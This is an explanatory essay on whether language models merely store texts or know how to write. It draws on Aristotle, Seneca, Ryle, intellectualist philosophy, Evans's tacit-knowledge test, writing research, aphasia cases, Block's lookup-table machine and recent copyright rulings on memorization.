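# Storing text and knowing how to write: which do language models do?

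## What is the difference between having texts and knowing how to write?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and writes by choosing one after another. Language models run ChatGPT and its rivals, and they produce letters, essays, stories and computer code on request. They can do this because they were trained on a vast collection of existing writing. Critics and defenders disagree about whether this training gives the program a store of other people's sentences, which it reproduces in pieces, or a skill in writing.

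Aristotle drew this distinction at the end of *On Sophistical Refutations*, his study of fallacies, where he complains about earlier teachers of debate. These paid teachers had their pupils memorize speeches, some rhetorical and some in the form of question and answer. The training was quick and crude, and it gave pupils "not the art but its products". Aristotle compares such a teacher to a man who promises to teach a cure for sore feet, but gives his pupil several kinds of shoes instead of teaching him shoemaking. He grants that the man has met a need, but the pupil still cannot make a shoe. Aristotle does not take the example further, but if none of the shoes fit, the pupil is no better off than before.

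The Roman philosopher Seneca tells a ruder story in his twenty-seventh letter to Lucilius. Calvisius Sabinus was a rich man who wanted to pass for learned but sometimes forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. So he bought slaves, one who knew Homer by heart, one who knew Hesiod, and one for each of the nine lyric poets. He kept them at the foot of his couch and pestered his dinner guests with verses the slaves supplied, though he often broke down in the middle of a word. Each slave had cost him a hundred thousand sesterces, and a hanger-on named Satellius Quadratus remarked that the same number of bookcases would have been cheaper. Sabinus still believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. Satellius therefore urged him to take up wrestling, even though he was pale and sickly, because he owned so many healthy slaves.

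The pupils Aristotle describes had memorized the speeches but had not learned the art. Sabinus had not even memorized the verses. His slaves knew them perfectly, but the joke about bookcases applies to them too, because a man who can only recite Homer does roughly what a bookcase does. Nothing in the story suggests that any of the eleven slaves could compose a line.

### The argument in its two forms

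The case against language models turns Aristotle's complaint on a machine:

1. A store of texts is not know-how.
2. A language model is only a store of texts, with a device for giving pieces of them back.
3. So a language model does not know how to write.

Know-how here is knowing how to do something, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted with knowing that something is so. Defenders of the models argue from the same starting point in the other direction:

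1. A store of texts cannot produce new text that fits a new demand.
2. Language models do produce new text that fits new demands.
3. So language models are more than stores of texts.

Both arguments are valid, but they cannot both be sound, because the critics' claim that a model only stores text contradicts the defenders' conclusion that it does more. Even if the defenders' conclusion is true, it doesn't establish that models know how to write, since a model could do more than store text and still fall well short of that skill.

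Critics and defenders of language models agree that having a store of texts falls short of knowing how to write. The defenders specify what the store lacks, which is a text for a need nobody foresaw. A critic therefore gains nothing by showing that reciting is not writing. The two sides disagree about whether a language model only stores text or knows how to write.

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the critics' slogan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the phrase as meaning that models glue linguistic forms together by probabilistic patterns without any reference to meaning. The phrase combines the charge that models lack skill in composing text with the charge that they mean nothing by it. These are separate charges, since a machine might write skilfully and mean nothing. In *Representation in large language models*,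 Yetman (2025) focuses on the first, describing the critics' view as the claim that a model works entirely by memorization and "stochastic table look-up". A lookup table pairs each possible input with a ready-made output, and a stochastic one leaves some of the choice to chance. The rival view is that a model forms internal states that carry information about some feature of its input or of the world, and that these states guide its behaviour. Yetman holds that this view is right for at least part of what models do.

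Yetman also explains why the dispute tends to stall. Some people take success at a task as proof of the capacity. Others discount any success because they have already decided how the machine produces it. They will describe even the defenders' best example, an apt piece of writing that no one has seen before, as retrieval from sources that nobody has traced yet. Examples of output will do little to persuade these critics without evidence about the mechanism.

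Linguistics has an argument similar to the critics'. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) sets it out as follows. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures, while language models are statistical models that learn from surface strings of words. According to the argument, Noam Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of surface strings cannot characterise such a system, so language models do not model language. The paper replies that modern models go beyond string statistics, and that a probabilistic model can still have structure, as some probabilistic grammars do. The argument is weakest where it infers what a model became from what it learned from. The store argument makes the same inference, but a bright pupil of those Greek professors, given only finished speeches, might have worked out how speeches are constructed.

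### How a model learns and how it writes

Training starts from a corpus, a large collection of texts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its datasets contain trillions of tokens. A token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Each distinct token gets a number, because the program can only work with numbers. The rest of the model consists of other numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts and which determine what the model does with its input.

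OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Plausible continuations include "right", "around" and "back". Suppose for simplicity that these three are the only tokens, and that a partly trained model gives them raw scores of 3, 2 and 1 (invented for this example). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, about 30.2.

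| Token | Raw score | e to that power | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 3 | 20.1 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| around | 2 | 7.4 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| back | 1 | 2.7 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

If the sentence in the corpus continues with "right", the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty would be about 1.10 for an untrained model that spread its probability evenly, and it is 0.41 for the model in the table. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller and moves on to other text, without copying the sentence into a file.

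The regional court in Munich had to establish how ChatGPT works before it could decide a copyright claim. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) explains how the program turns probabilities into finished text. A setting called temperature controls how readily the program chooses less likely tokens. At zero it always takes the most likely token. Low values raise the odds of the most likely tokens, as the last column of the table shows, and high values make the odds more even. The program may also discard all except the few most likely candidates before it draws one at random. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole sequence through the model again to get the next one, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can bring different answers.

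In pretraining, a model learns to predict the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to the Munich court, developers first train the model on selected prompts paired with ideal answers, then have people compare different answers to the same prompt for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness. Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a program can check. Post-training fits poorly with the idea that a model only stores text, because a judgment that one answer is more polite than another contains no passage to store, yet it changes what the model writes. A critic can reply that such judgments only train the model to choose better from the text it has stored.

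### No text files, and why that settles little

After training, a language model consists of a very large set of numbers and the code that uses them. Anyone inspecting it would find no sentences. OpenAI has drawn a strong conclusion from this. *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases" and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has learned from long study without storing the materials in her head. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likewise said that these networks store weights and no text.

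Downes (2024), who quotes Hinton and agrees with him, uses a toy model to show how this is possible. The model records only which words are next to each other in the sentence "Mary had a little lamb". Following the links from "Mary" gives the sentence back. Adding the links from "What a nice lamb" makes the path fork after "a", so "Mary" can now lead to either "Mary had a little lamb" or "Mary had a nice lamb", which was in neither input. Downes concludes that describing these systems as containing a copy of a work misrepresents them.

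The toy does not support so strong a claim. Before the second sentence is added, the links contain no file, yet they produce only the nursery rhyme, and someone who had lost the rhyme could recover it from them. The fork produces "Mary had a nice lamb", which is a new sentence but took no skill, so the defenders have to base their argument on new text that fits a new demand.

The same thing can happen in a full-sized model. The probability that a model will produce a given passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. If it assigns 0.5 to each token of a fifty-token passage, the chance of producing the whole passage is less than one in a quadrillion. If it assigns 0.99 to each, the chance is about 60 per cent, so the model will produce the passage more often than not, even though the words aren't written down anywhere inside it. Researchers say that such a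 model has memorized the passage, and they call getting the passage out extraction.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain to lawyers that weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, in a format quite unlike a database. For some works, those relationships are strong enough that the model can generate the work. They think that "storage", "memory" and "compression" are each helpful but misleading descriptions of this, and that no blanket statement about memorization is safe. Cooper and James Grimmelmann had already argued, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), that every large generative model memorizes some portion of its training data and that the memorized portion is in the model. The size of that portion has to be measured. Even OpenAI concedes that its models on rare occasions repeat text, most often text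 that appears on many websites, and calls this a failure of the learning process. It may be a failure, but it is hard to see how a model could repeat a text without having kept any of it.

This was essentially the dispute in Munich when GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the words of each song by title and got back recognisable versions. OpenAI objected that a user can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a riddle in thirteen parts. It asked for another word for "without breath", for six times six, for the missing word in a set phrase, and so on, and the answers together made lines from two of the songs. The court, LG München I, thought the demonstration supported GEMA. The riddle had supplied the lyrics, while GEMA's questions had supplied little more than a title. Since the lyrics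 were also too long and complex for chance to explain, the court concluded that the words must have come from the model.

The court held that the model contained the lyrics in reproducible form, even if only as probability values. It pointed to the MP3 file, which discards much of the recorded sound but still counts as a copy of the song, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. The result was the same whether the lyrics were described as stored or as learned patterns.

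A British judge reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. In Getty Images v Stability AI, a case about an image generator, she found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns and features, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports. OpenAI has appealed, according to dpa-AFX's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*, a German news agency report from July 2026, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November. German scholars also disagree. Förster (2026) records one critic's objection that a model's parameters represent no particular work. The objection has some merit, because the parameters that reproduce a song lyric also help produce everything else the model writes, while every number in a JPEG file helps encode a single picture. The comparison with compressed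 files therefore holds only in part.

The courts' disagreement over the word "store" matters less for the question about writing, though, than it does for copyright. A model that contains no text files may still keep texts. But the critics' argument requires a model to be *only* a store, and the recovery of nine lyrics does not show that. Many poets have known Homer by heart and also written poems of their own.

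### Models with and without a library at hand

Sabinus could manage a few lines of Homer only with his slaves in the room. We need a similar distinction between a language model alone and one that can look things up, because many of the products people use can search the web or a set of documents while they write. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI uses one crawler, a program that collects web pages, to gather pages for training and another for ChatGPT's search function.

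A search adds the text it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's request. The model can then quote a page accurately without having stored any of it in its parameters. An exact quotation from a chatbot that searches is therefore not evidence of memorization, and the information in a well-informed paragraph may come from a page found seconds earlier. GEMA's lawyers made sure that the chatbot did not search online in their tests, so they tested the model alone.

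Unlike the bare model, the search engine built by ROSS Intelligence, a legal research firm, could only retrieve text. It answered plain-language legal questions with passages from existing judicial opinions. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the firm trained it on roughly 25,000 memoranda, which paired legal questions with passages and labelled each passage by how well it answered. When a United States appeals court ruled against ROSS in September 2026, it distinguished the product from systems that can generate original expression. The engine had learned from its training which passage suits which question, but it never wrote a sentence. OpenAI's contrast between learning machines and databases leaves out the possibility that a machine can learn a great deal and still only retrieve text.

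## What would count as knowing how to write?

If a machine can learn a great deal and still only retrieve text, learning does not prove that it can write. Good output does not prove it either, since a retrieved page may be excellent. Ryle describes the same difficulty in judging people in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises from which it follows, but nobody calls the parrot logical. A schoolboy who answers a multiplication problem by rote while thinking about cricket sounds the same as one who gives that answer after working it out. Ryle concludes that to judge a performance we have to look at what else the performer can do.

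### Ryle on knowing how

Ryle argues that a boy knows how to play chess if he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes them, even if he learned by watching and never heard a rule. A boy who can only recite the rules does not know how to play. Knowing how to play therefore does not consist in knowing facts, such as that bishops move diagonally. Ryle draws the same distinction in writing, where he says some literary critics have stated admirable rules of prose style in terrible prose, and others have defended silly theories of good writing in brilliant English.

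His target was a doctrine that he called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, an act is intelligent only because the agent has first considered some truth about how to do it, so that a cook recites the recipe to himself and then cooks. Ryle's main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that nobody can act intelligently without first considering a suitable instruction, and doing so intelligently.
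2. Considering instructions is itself something that people do well or badly. A man about to save a swimmer could call to mind any of thousands of maxims, and it would be silly of him to think of a recipe.
3. So he would first have to consider a further instruction, about which instruction to consider.
4. That one would require another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

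Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, gives a more everyday version. The instruction sheet for a flat-packed bed helps only a person who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed its own sheet, the buyer would also need a sheet on how to follow sheets. People must therefore be able to do some things without instructions.

The regress applies to stored texts as well as stored rules. A drawer of model letters is useful only to someone who can tell which letter suits the occasion and what to change in it. A second drawer, full of advice on choosing letters, would also need someone who knew how to apply the advice.

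Ryle also separates skill from habit. In a habit, he writes, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", while in a skill each performance takes account of the ones before. Recruits learn to slope arms by drill, repeating the movement until they can do it without thinking. They learn marksmanship by training, which uses criticism and example to develop their own judgment.

A soldier who hits the bull's-eye once may be skilled or just lucky. If he is skilled, he can get near it again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably land closer. Ryle would also consider the soldier's past record, his excuses and the advice he gives his neighbour. No single sign is enough to tell skill from luck, but a modest number of different performances usually is. Similarly, one good letter tells us little about whether its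 author knows how to write.

Hertzberg accepts the regress but not the contrast with habit. "Automatically" can describe a lapse, as when a man drops his briefcase in the bin and walks on with the rubbish, but it can also describe mastery, as when a driver gets through London traffic while discussing Kant. Nearly every skilled performance has parts that need no attention. This seems right. A practised writer, for example, gives little thought to spelling or to "Yours sincerely". Using stock phrases in a letter therefore does not count against its author's skill, though being unable to depart from them when the occasion changed would.

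To pass Ryle's tests, a machine would have to meet many different demands, and we could apply the tests without examining its internal workings. But Ryle asks for more than regular success. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we credit the people who regulated the clock and trained the seal. For Ryle, intelligence means applying standards as well as meeting them, and it shows in a readiness to detect and correct lapses and to improve on successes. A machine that wrote faultless letters on most days but carried on regardless after a mistake would be closer to the clock.

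### The intellectualist reply

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Their argument starts from grammar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if there is a place where she knows she could find one. By the same reasoning, she knows how to play the piano if there is a way of playing that she knows is a way for her to play.

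An obvious objection is that someone can learn a fact of this sort without learning the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil that he could swim like that. The pupil now knows of a way to swim but still can't swim. Intellectualists commonly answer that he must grasp the fact in a practical way, which watching someone else does not teach him to do. Critics object that this practical grasp is just know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese, who defends a version of intellectualism, has tried to make the idea more exact by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. Someone who grasps swimming in that form has instructions he can already execute, which the pupil lacks.

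Stanley and Williamson answer the regress by denying that people must stop to consider a fact in order to use it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, usually without thinking about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects that this leaves the person's success unexplained. She asks why we should suppose that the agent grasps a fact at all if some hidden mechanism applies the right one at the right moment. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, points out that the regress is a problem for Ryle too, because people can also use their know-how well or badly. The regress probably can't settle the dispute between the two sides, but it does rule out an agent who must look something up before every step.

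Both sides agree that reliably succeeding at something is not enough for knowing how to do it. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. She succeeds every time, but the smoke does not bother him. He hates the way she taps her cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie is able to annoy Joe but does not know how to. A machine would be in the same position if its letters pleased readers for reasons unrelated to anything that guided its writing.

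Even under intellectualism, storing a great deal of text does not amount to knowing how to write. A stored sonnet is not a truth about how to write sonnets. Even a machine that had memorized every handbook on the sonnet would be no better off than the swimming pupil, unless it held the instructions in a form it could carry out. An intellectualist would want to find something inside the machine that represents a way of writing and guides what it writes.

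A fixed stock of facts also seems a poor explanation of how people handle new situations. Stanley and Williamson replied to this objection in 2017 by describing skills as dispositions to know. On this view, a skilled writer given an unusual commission comes to know what it needs. Pavese objects that such a disposition results in knowledge, not action, so it leaves out skilled people's control over what they do. The account would also make ordinary eyesight a skill.

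### Control

Pavese defines skills as abilities that people actively learn and typically exercise through controlled action. Her example is Artemisia Gentileschi, a Baroque painter who inherited a talent from her father but still needed years of training. Control includes being able to adjust an action while doing it and to choose whether to use a skill. A chess player who sees that castling is the best move may decide to lose and still be just as good at chess.

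Rote repetition is enough to form a habit, but Pavese argues that expertise takes practice aimed at finding and fixing mistakes, and that feedback from others speeds up the process. She infers that a skill must include a state of knowledge that feedback and practice can revise. She also treats skill as more demanding than know-how, since many mediocre painters know how to paint.

On this view, a machine with skill in writing would be able to change direction partway through a text, use criticism and write badly on purpose. Writing badly on purpose is a useful test, provided that the request is too specific for a stored example to meet it. A writer who can spoil a given letter in a specified way, and leave the rest alone, must have some understanding of what made the letter coherent. Pavese is discussing people who practise in order to improve, though whether writing needs an intention is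 a separate dispute.

### Two speakers with a hundred sentences

Ryle's tests concern what a performer does, but the same behavior can have different causes in different performers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* recounts W. V. Quine's example of boys learning English at two Danish schools. One school teaches from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the other from a streamlined modern one. The boys all end up sounding alike, though different rules guide each group.

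Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) proposes a way to tell such cases apart. Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names, for John, Harry and so on, and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy". Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both can say and understand everything in the language, so nobody could tell them apart by talking with them in it. Evans suggested observing which sentences each speaker starts or stops understanding together.

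| What happens | Speaker with 100 separate items | Speaker with 20 words and a way to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets one item | Loses one sentence | Loses one word, and with it ten sentences |
| Hears an eleventh name in one sentence and learns what it means | Gains one sentence | Gains ten sentences |
| Finds out that "Harry" names someone else | Has to correct ten items, one by one | Corrects one word, and ten meanings change |

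If the speaker with words forgets one sentence about Harry, we should expect the other nine to be lost with it, whereas the speaker with the list would lose all ten together only by coincidence. Wright (1986) describes the general idea as a constraint on theories of meaning, which requires their form to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's abilities.

Martin Davies turned this into an explicit condition. When several performances share a pattern, as the ten sentences about Harry do, he asks whether some mechanism inside the system "operates as a causal common factor" in all of them (quoted in Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). The speaker with twenty words learned the meaning of "Harry" once, and that helps to produce all ten sentences, whereas the speaker with the list learned each sentence separately. Budding applies the condition to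 language models and explains how an experiment could reveal the difference. Changing a common cause should change every output that depends on it, while changing one entry in a list should affect only that entry.

Davies also saw that patterns of loss can mislead. Suppose a speaker has memorized a hundred separate sentences, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of cells that two nutrients keep alive. One nutrient reaches the cells row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to one row or column is blocked, the speaker will lose ten related sentences together, just as if they had forgotten a word. But the speaker has only a list of sentences, and the nutrients keep the cells alive regardless of the information in them.

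Davies therefore added revision to the test, asking whether a speaker who corrects one sentence about Harry also changes the other nine to match. Revision can also distinguish a speaker who has one general rule for combining words from a speaker who has a separate copy of the rule built into each of the ten predicates. The second speaker would have to learn any change in the rule ten times.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on a philosopher's blog, raises the possibility that an equally odd mechanism might also imitate revision. Perhaps it might, but an accident that imitated gain, loss and revision together would be strange, and an experimenter who can alter the system's internals does not have to wait for accidents.

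Whether the speaker with twenty words knows the rule is a separate question. Evans himself denied that the speaker's grasp of the rule is a belief. Someone who believes that the soup contains cyanide can use that belief to stay alive, warn friends or get rid of enemies, but a speaker can use the rule for combining names and predicates only to speak and understand the language. The blog essay goes further and concludes that this grasp is not knowledge of any kind.

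A more serious limit of the test is that it detects only parts and a way of combining them, and skill in writing takes more than that. The speaker with twenty words can tell us that Harry is bald and that John is happy, but will never write anything worth reading.

### What writers do

Linda Flower and John Hayes studied what writing involves by asking people to think aloud as they wrote. In one task, writers described their jobs for the teenage readers of the magazine *Seventeen*. In *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), Flower and Hayes used transcripts of these sessions to distinguish three processes. Planning covers finding ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means putting the ideas into words. Reviewing means rereading the text, judging it and revising it.

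Writers move between these processes in no fixed order. They may break off in mid-sentence to revise the plan, or discover while revising that the piece needs another idea. Their goals can change too, because an author may read a paragraph she has written and realise that she wanted to say something else. A known weakness of the method is that people can report only the thinking they notice, and talking may disturb the writing. It probably makes composition look more deliberate than it is. Still, most people who have written a difficult letter will recognise the description.

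Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia compared beginners with experts in *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987). They found that children mostly write by what they call knowledge telling. The child takes the topic and the type of text as cues, remembers something that fits, writes it down, and then uses the text so far as the cue for the next thing. The piece ends when the child can't remember anything more to add. A twelve-year-old described his own method to them in similar terms.

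Experienced writers more often rework what they know, which Bereiter and Scardamalia call knowledge transforming. They decide what to say and how to say it to their readers at the same time, and each decision affects the other. An author looking for a clearer word may find that the idea is muddled and has to be changed.

Knowledge telling partly fits both sides of the dispute about language models. The child retrieves material from memory piece by piece, which can look like retrieving stored text. But the child retrieves ideas and puts them into new sentences, which a store of text can't do. A machine that wrote this way would know how to write, as a twelve-year-old does, but would lack much of the skill. We can't tell which method a writer uses from the fact that the words come out one at a time, because experts write that way too.

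### When reciting and composing come apart

Brain injury can leave a person, much like Sabinus's slaves, able to recite but not to compose. The nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson noticed that patients who had lost the ability to make statements could often still swear or say set phrases.

Norman Geschwind and colleagues described an extreme case in *Isolation of the Speech Area* (1968). Carbon monoxide had severely damaged a young woman's brain. In the years that followed, she made no statements of her own and gave no sign of understanding what people said to her. But she repeated their words, completed familiar rhymes when someone began them, and sang along to songs. She even learned new songs.

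The opposite loss also occurs. *Disruption of automatic speech following a right basal ganglia lesion* (Lynn Speedie and colleagues, 1993) describes a 75-year-old man who could no longer recite familiar verses after damage deep in the right side of his brain. His singing and swearing also suffered, but he could still put together his own sentences in both of his languages, French and Hebrew. Since people can lose either ability and keep the other, composing seems unlikely to be just a more elaborate form of reciting.

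Other patients have trouble earlier in the process. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients with frontal lobe damage who could repeat sentences and name objects but could hardly begin a connected statement of their own. He called the condition dynamic aphasia and linked it to a failure of planning.

Amnesia also separates skill from memory. After brain surgery, the patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Critics of intellectualism take this as evidence that a skill can improve without any gain in knowledge of facts. Intellectualists reply that someone had to explain the task to HM again before each trial, so he needed facts to begin.

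None of these cases involves writing essays, and most of the evidence comes from single patients with untidy injuries. But they do show that reciting and composing can separate in people, so it is reasonable to look for the same separation in a machine. Finding it would tell us more than failing to find it, because the two could share most of their machinery and still be different abilities, as walking and dancing are.

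### Six marks

The six criteria below should distinguish a writer from an ordinary store of texts. Such a store holds a large but limited number of texts and returns them whole or in pieces.

| Mark | What a store would do | What a writer would do |
|---|---|---|
| New demands | Return the nearest text it holds, which fits only if an earlier author met much the same demand | Produce a text that fits, perhaps less well as the demand grows stranger |
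| Joint constraints | Satisfy a combination only if some stored text already does | Satisfy several at once, giving way on one to save another |
| Revision on request | Return the same text again, or a different one | Change what the reader asked for, keep the rest, and repair whatever the change upset |
| Planning ahead | Show only such planning as the original authors put into the pieces | Make early choices that prepare for later ones, and alter them when the goal changes |
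| Separability from recitation | Lose its output along with the stored texts | Go on composing when recitation fails |
| Judged quality | Match its best authors where a stored text fits, and drop sharply elsewhere | Keep to roughly the same standard on familiar and unfamiliar tasks |

Requests that combine several constraints are hard to meet from a store of texts, for the reason Evans's example shows. Suppose a request can vary in six respects, such as subject, reader, form, length, tone and point of view, with ten options for each. A store needs a text for each of a million combinations, while a writer needs to master sixty options and be able to combine them. This comparison understates the writer's task a little, since combining the options is most of the difficulty.

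Revision on request comes closest to Davies's condition. If a reader asks a writer to turn the landlord in a story into the narrator's sister, the writer will also change the pronouns, the quarrel about rent and probably the ending. A store of text might happen to hold a version with a sister in it, but that version would be unlikely to match the first everywhere else. Separability is the only mark that researchers have to interfere with the machine to test. They can look for the other five in its output, though the output may leave doubt about whether a plan existed before the words.

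The quality of the writing is the evidence that needs the most careful interpretation. A machine that only stores text will beat nearly every living poet if it holds a passage of Homer that suits the request, so high marks from judges are evidence of skill only when the text is new. Low marks do not show that a machine only stores text, because it may know how to write but do it badly, as many people do.

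## Could a large enough store of text write by itself?

An ordinary store of texts fails most of the six tests because eventually someone asks for a text it does not hold. A store with a suitable text for every request would never fail in that way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined such a store and argued that it would have no intelligence.

### Block's machine

Block was attacking an idea that grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The idea is that intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. To refute it, Block needed a machine that had the capacity without the intelligence. He described one that works like this:

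1. Programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep only the series that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they give this speaker a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
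4. When the judge answers, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

A second version saves space by storing the conversations as a tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point.

Such a machine could handle any request. If the judge asked for a limerick about a lost umbrella and then wanted the umbrella changed to a hat, some stored conversation would contain both requests and two good limericks. Judged by its output, the machine would show five of the six marks of a writer. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it.

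Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that someone else thought of. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who has to hear the questions, the machine's programmers finish their work before the judge sits down. Block also imagines a man who looks like a genius at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

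If Block is right about his machine, even a complete account of what a system would say in every possible conversation would not settle how it produces what it says. That is a problem for Ryle's advice to look at what else a performer can do, because this machine can do everything else too. Only the test that interferes with the mechanism would expose it. If we erased one of its conversations, it would lose that conversation and no other, like Evans's speaker who learned a hundred sentences separately. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues however that we should judge whether the machine is intelligent by its linguistic behavior, not by the nature of its processes.

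Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, but he admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. He also denies that every machine merely displays the intelligence of its makers. If engineers built one with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. His argument therefore shows that a machine that converses perfectly could be a mere store of text, but not that any actual machine is one. Even such a store would depend on the skill of the people who wrote the text.

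### The counting reply

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a store. Block quotes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the estimated 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe.

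Block replies that his machine, which he says is meant to substitute memory for intelligence, only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were just the capacity to give sensible answers, even an imaginary machine that gave them without intelligence would refute the definition. He suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but concedes that they only postpone the explosion in its size.

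This is a fair defence of a claim about what a word means, but it doesn't help someone decide whether an actual machine is a store. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is conceivable but rules it out with a very weak assumption about what can physically exist. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a questioner puts unpredictable questions to someone who claims to have some ability. Enough correct answers make bluffing extremely unlikely, though still logically possible. A judge in a Turing Test can gather the same kind of evidence. Since no physical store could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, a machine that keeps replying sensibly must be doing something other than looking up its replies. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument might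 still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind? (2021)* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a similar table and points out that it would be finite but too large to fit inside the observable universe. A lookup table uses memory in place of computation, which can be sensible for small jobs. Sloan (2025), in *What's the smallest possible LLM?*, gives the example of squaring the numbers from one to ten. A programmer can write a rule that multiplies a number by itself, or list the ten answers, from 1 to 100. The two programs give the same results up to ten, but the list has no entry for eleven.

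Sloan also calculates how large a table would need to be to replace a language model. He assumes a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and an input of up to 200,000 tokens, roughly the specifications of a model released in 2025. The table would need 65,000^200,000 entries, a number with more than 960,000 digits.

The text collections developers actually use are tiny by comparison. Suppose a writer has ten sensible choices for each word of a twenty-word sentence, which gives 10^20 possible sentences. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has at most 1.5 × 10^13 places where a twenty-word passage could start, so it can contain at most one in 6.7 million of them. Ten choices may be too many, since only a few words can sensibly follow "Yours" at the end of a letter. But with fewer choices per word, the text only has to be a little longer before the possible passages outnumber those the corpus can hold.

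| Sensible choices per word | Possible 20-word texts | Most that the corpus could hold | Length at which possible texts outnumber starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 1 in 6.7 million | 14 words |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10^13 | about 16% | 19 words |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10^9 | all of them | 28 words |
| 2 | about 1 million | all of them | 44 words |

Even with only two choices per word, a fairly long sentence has more possible versions than a store could hold. But people don't make requests at random, which weakens this argument. Thousands of people have written to thank an aunt for a jumper, so a store could probably supply a decent letter. Counting possible sentences is good evidence against retrieval only when a request is so unusual that no one is likely to have written a response to it before.

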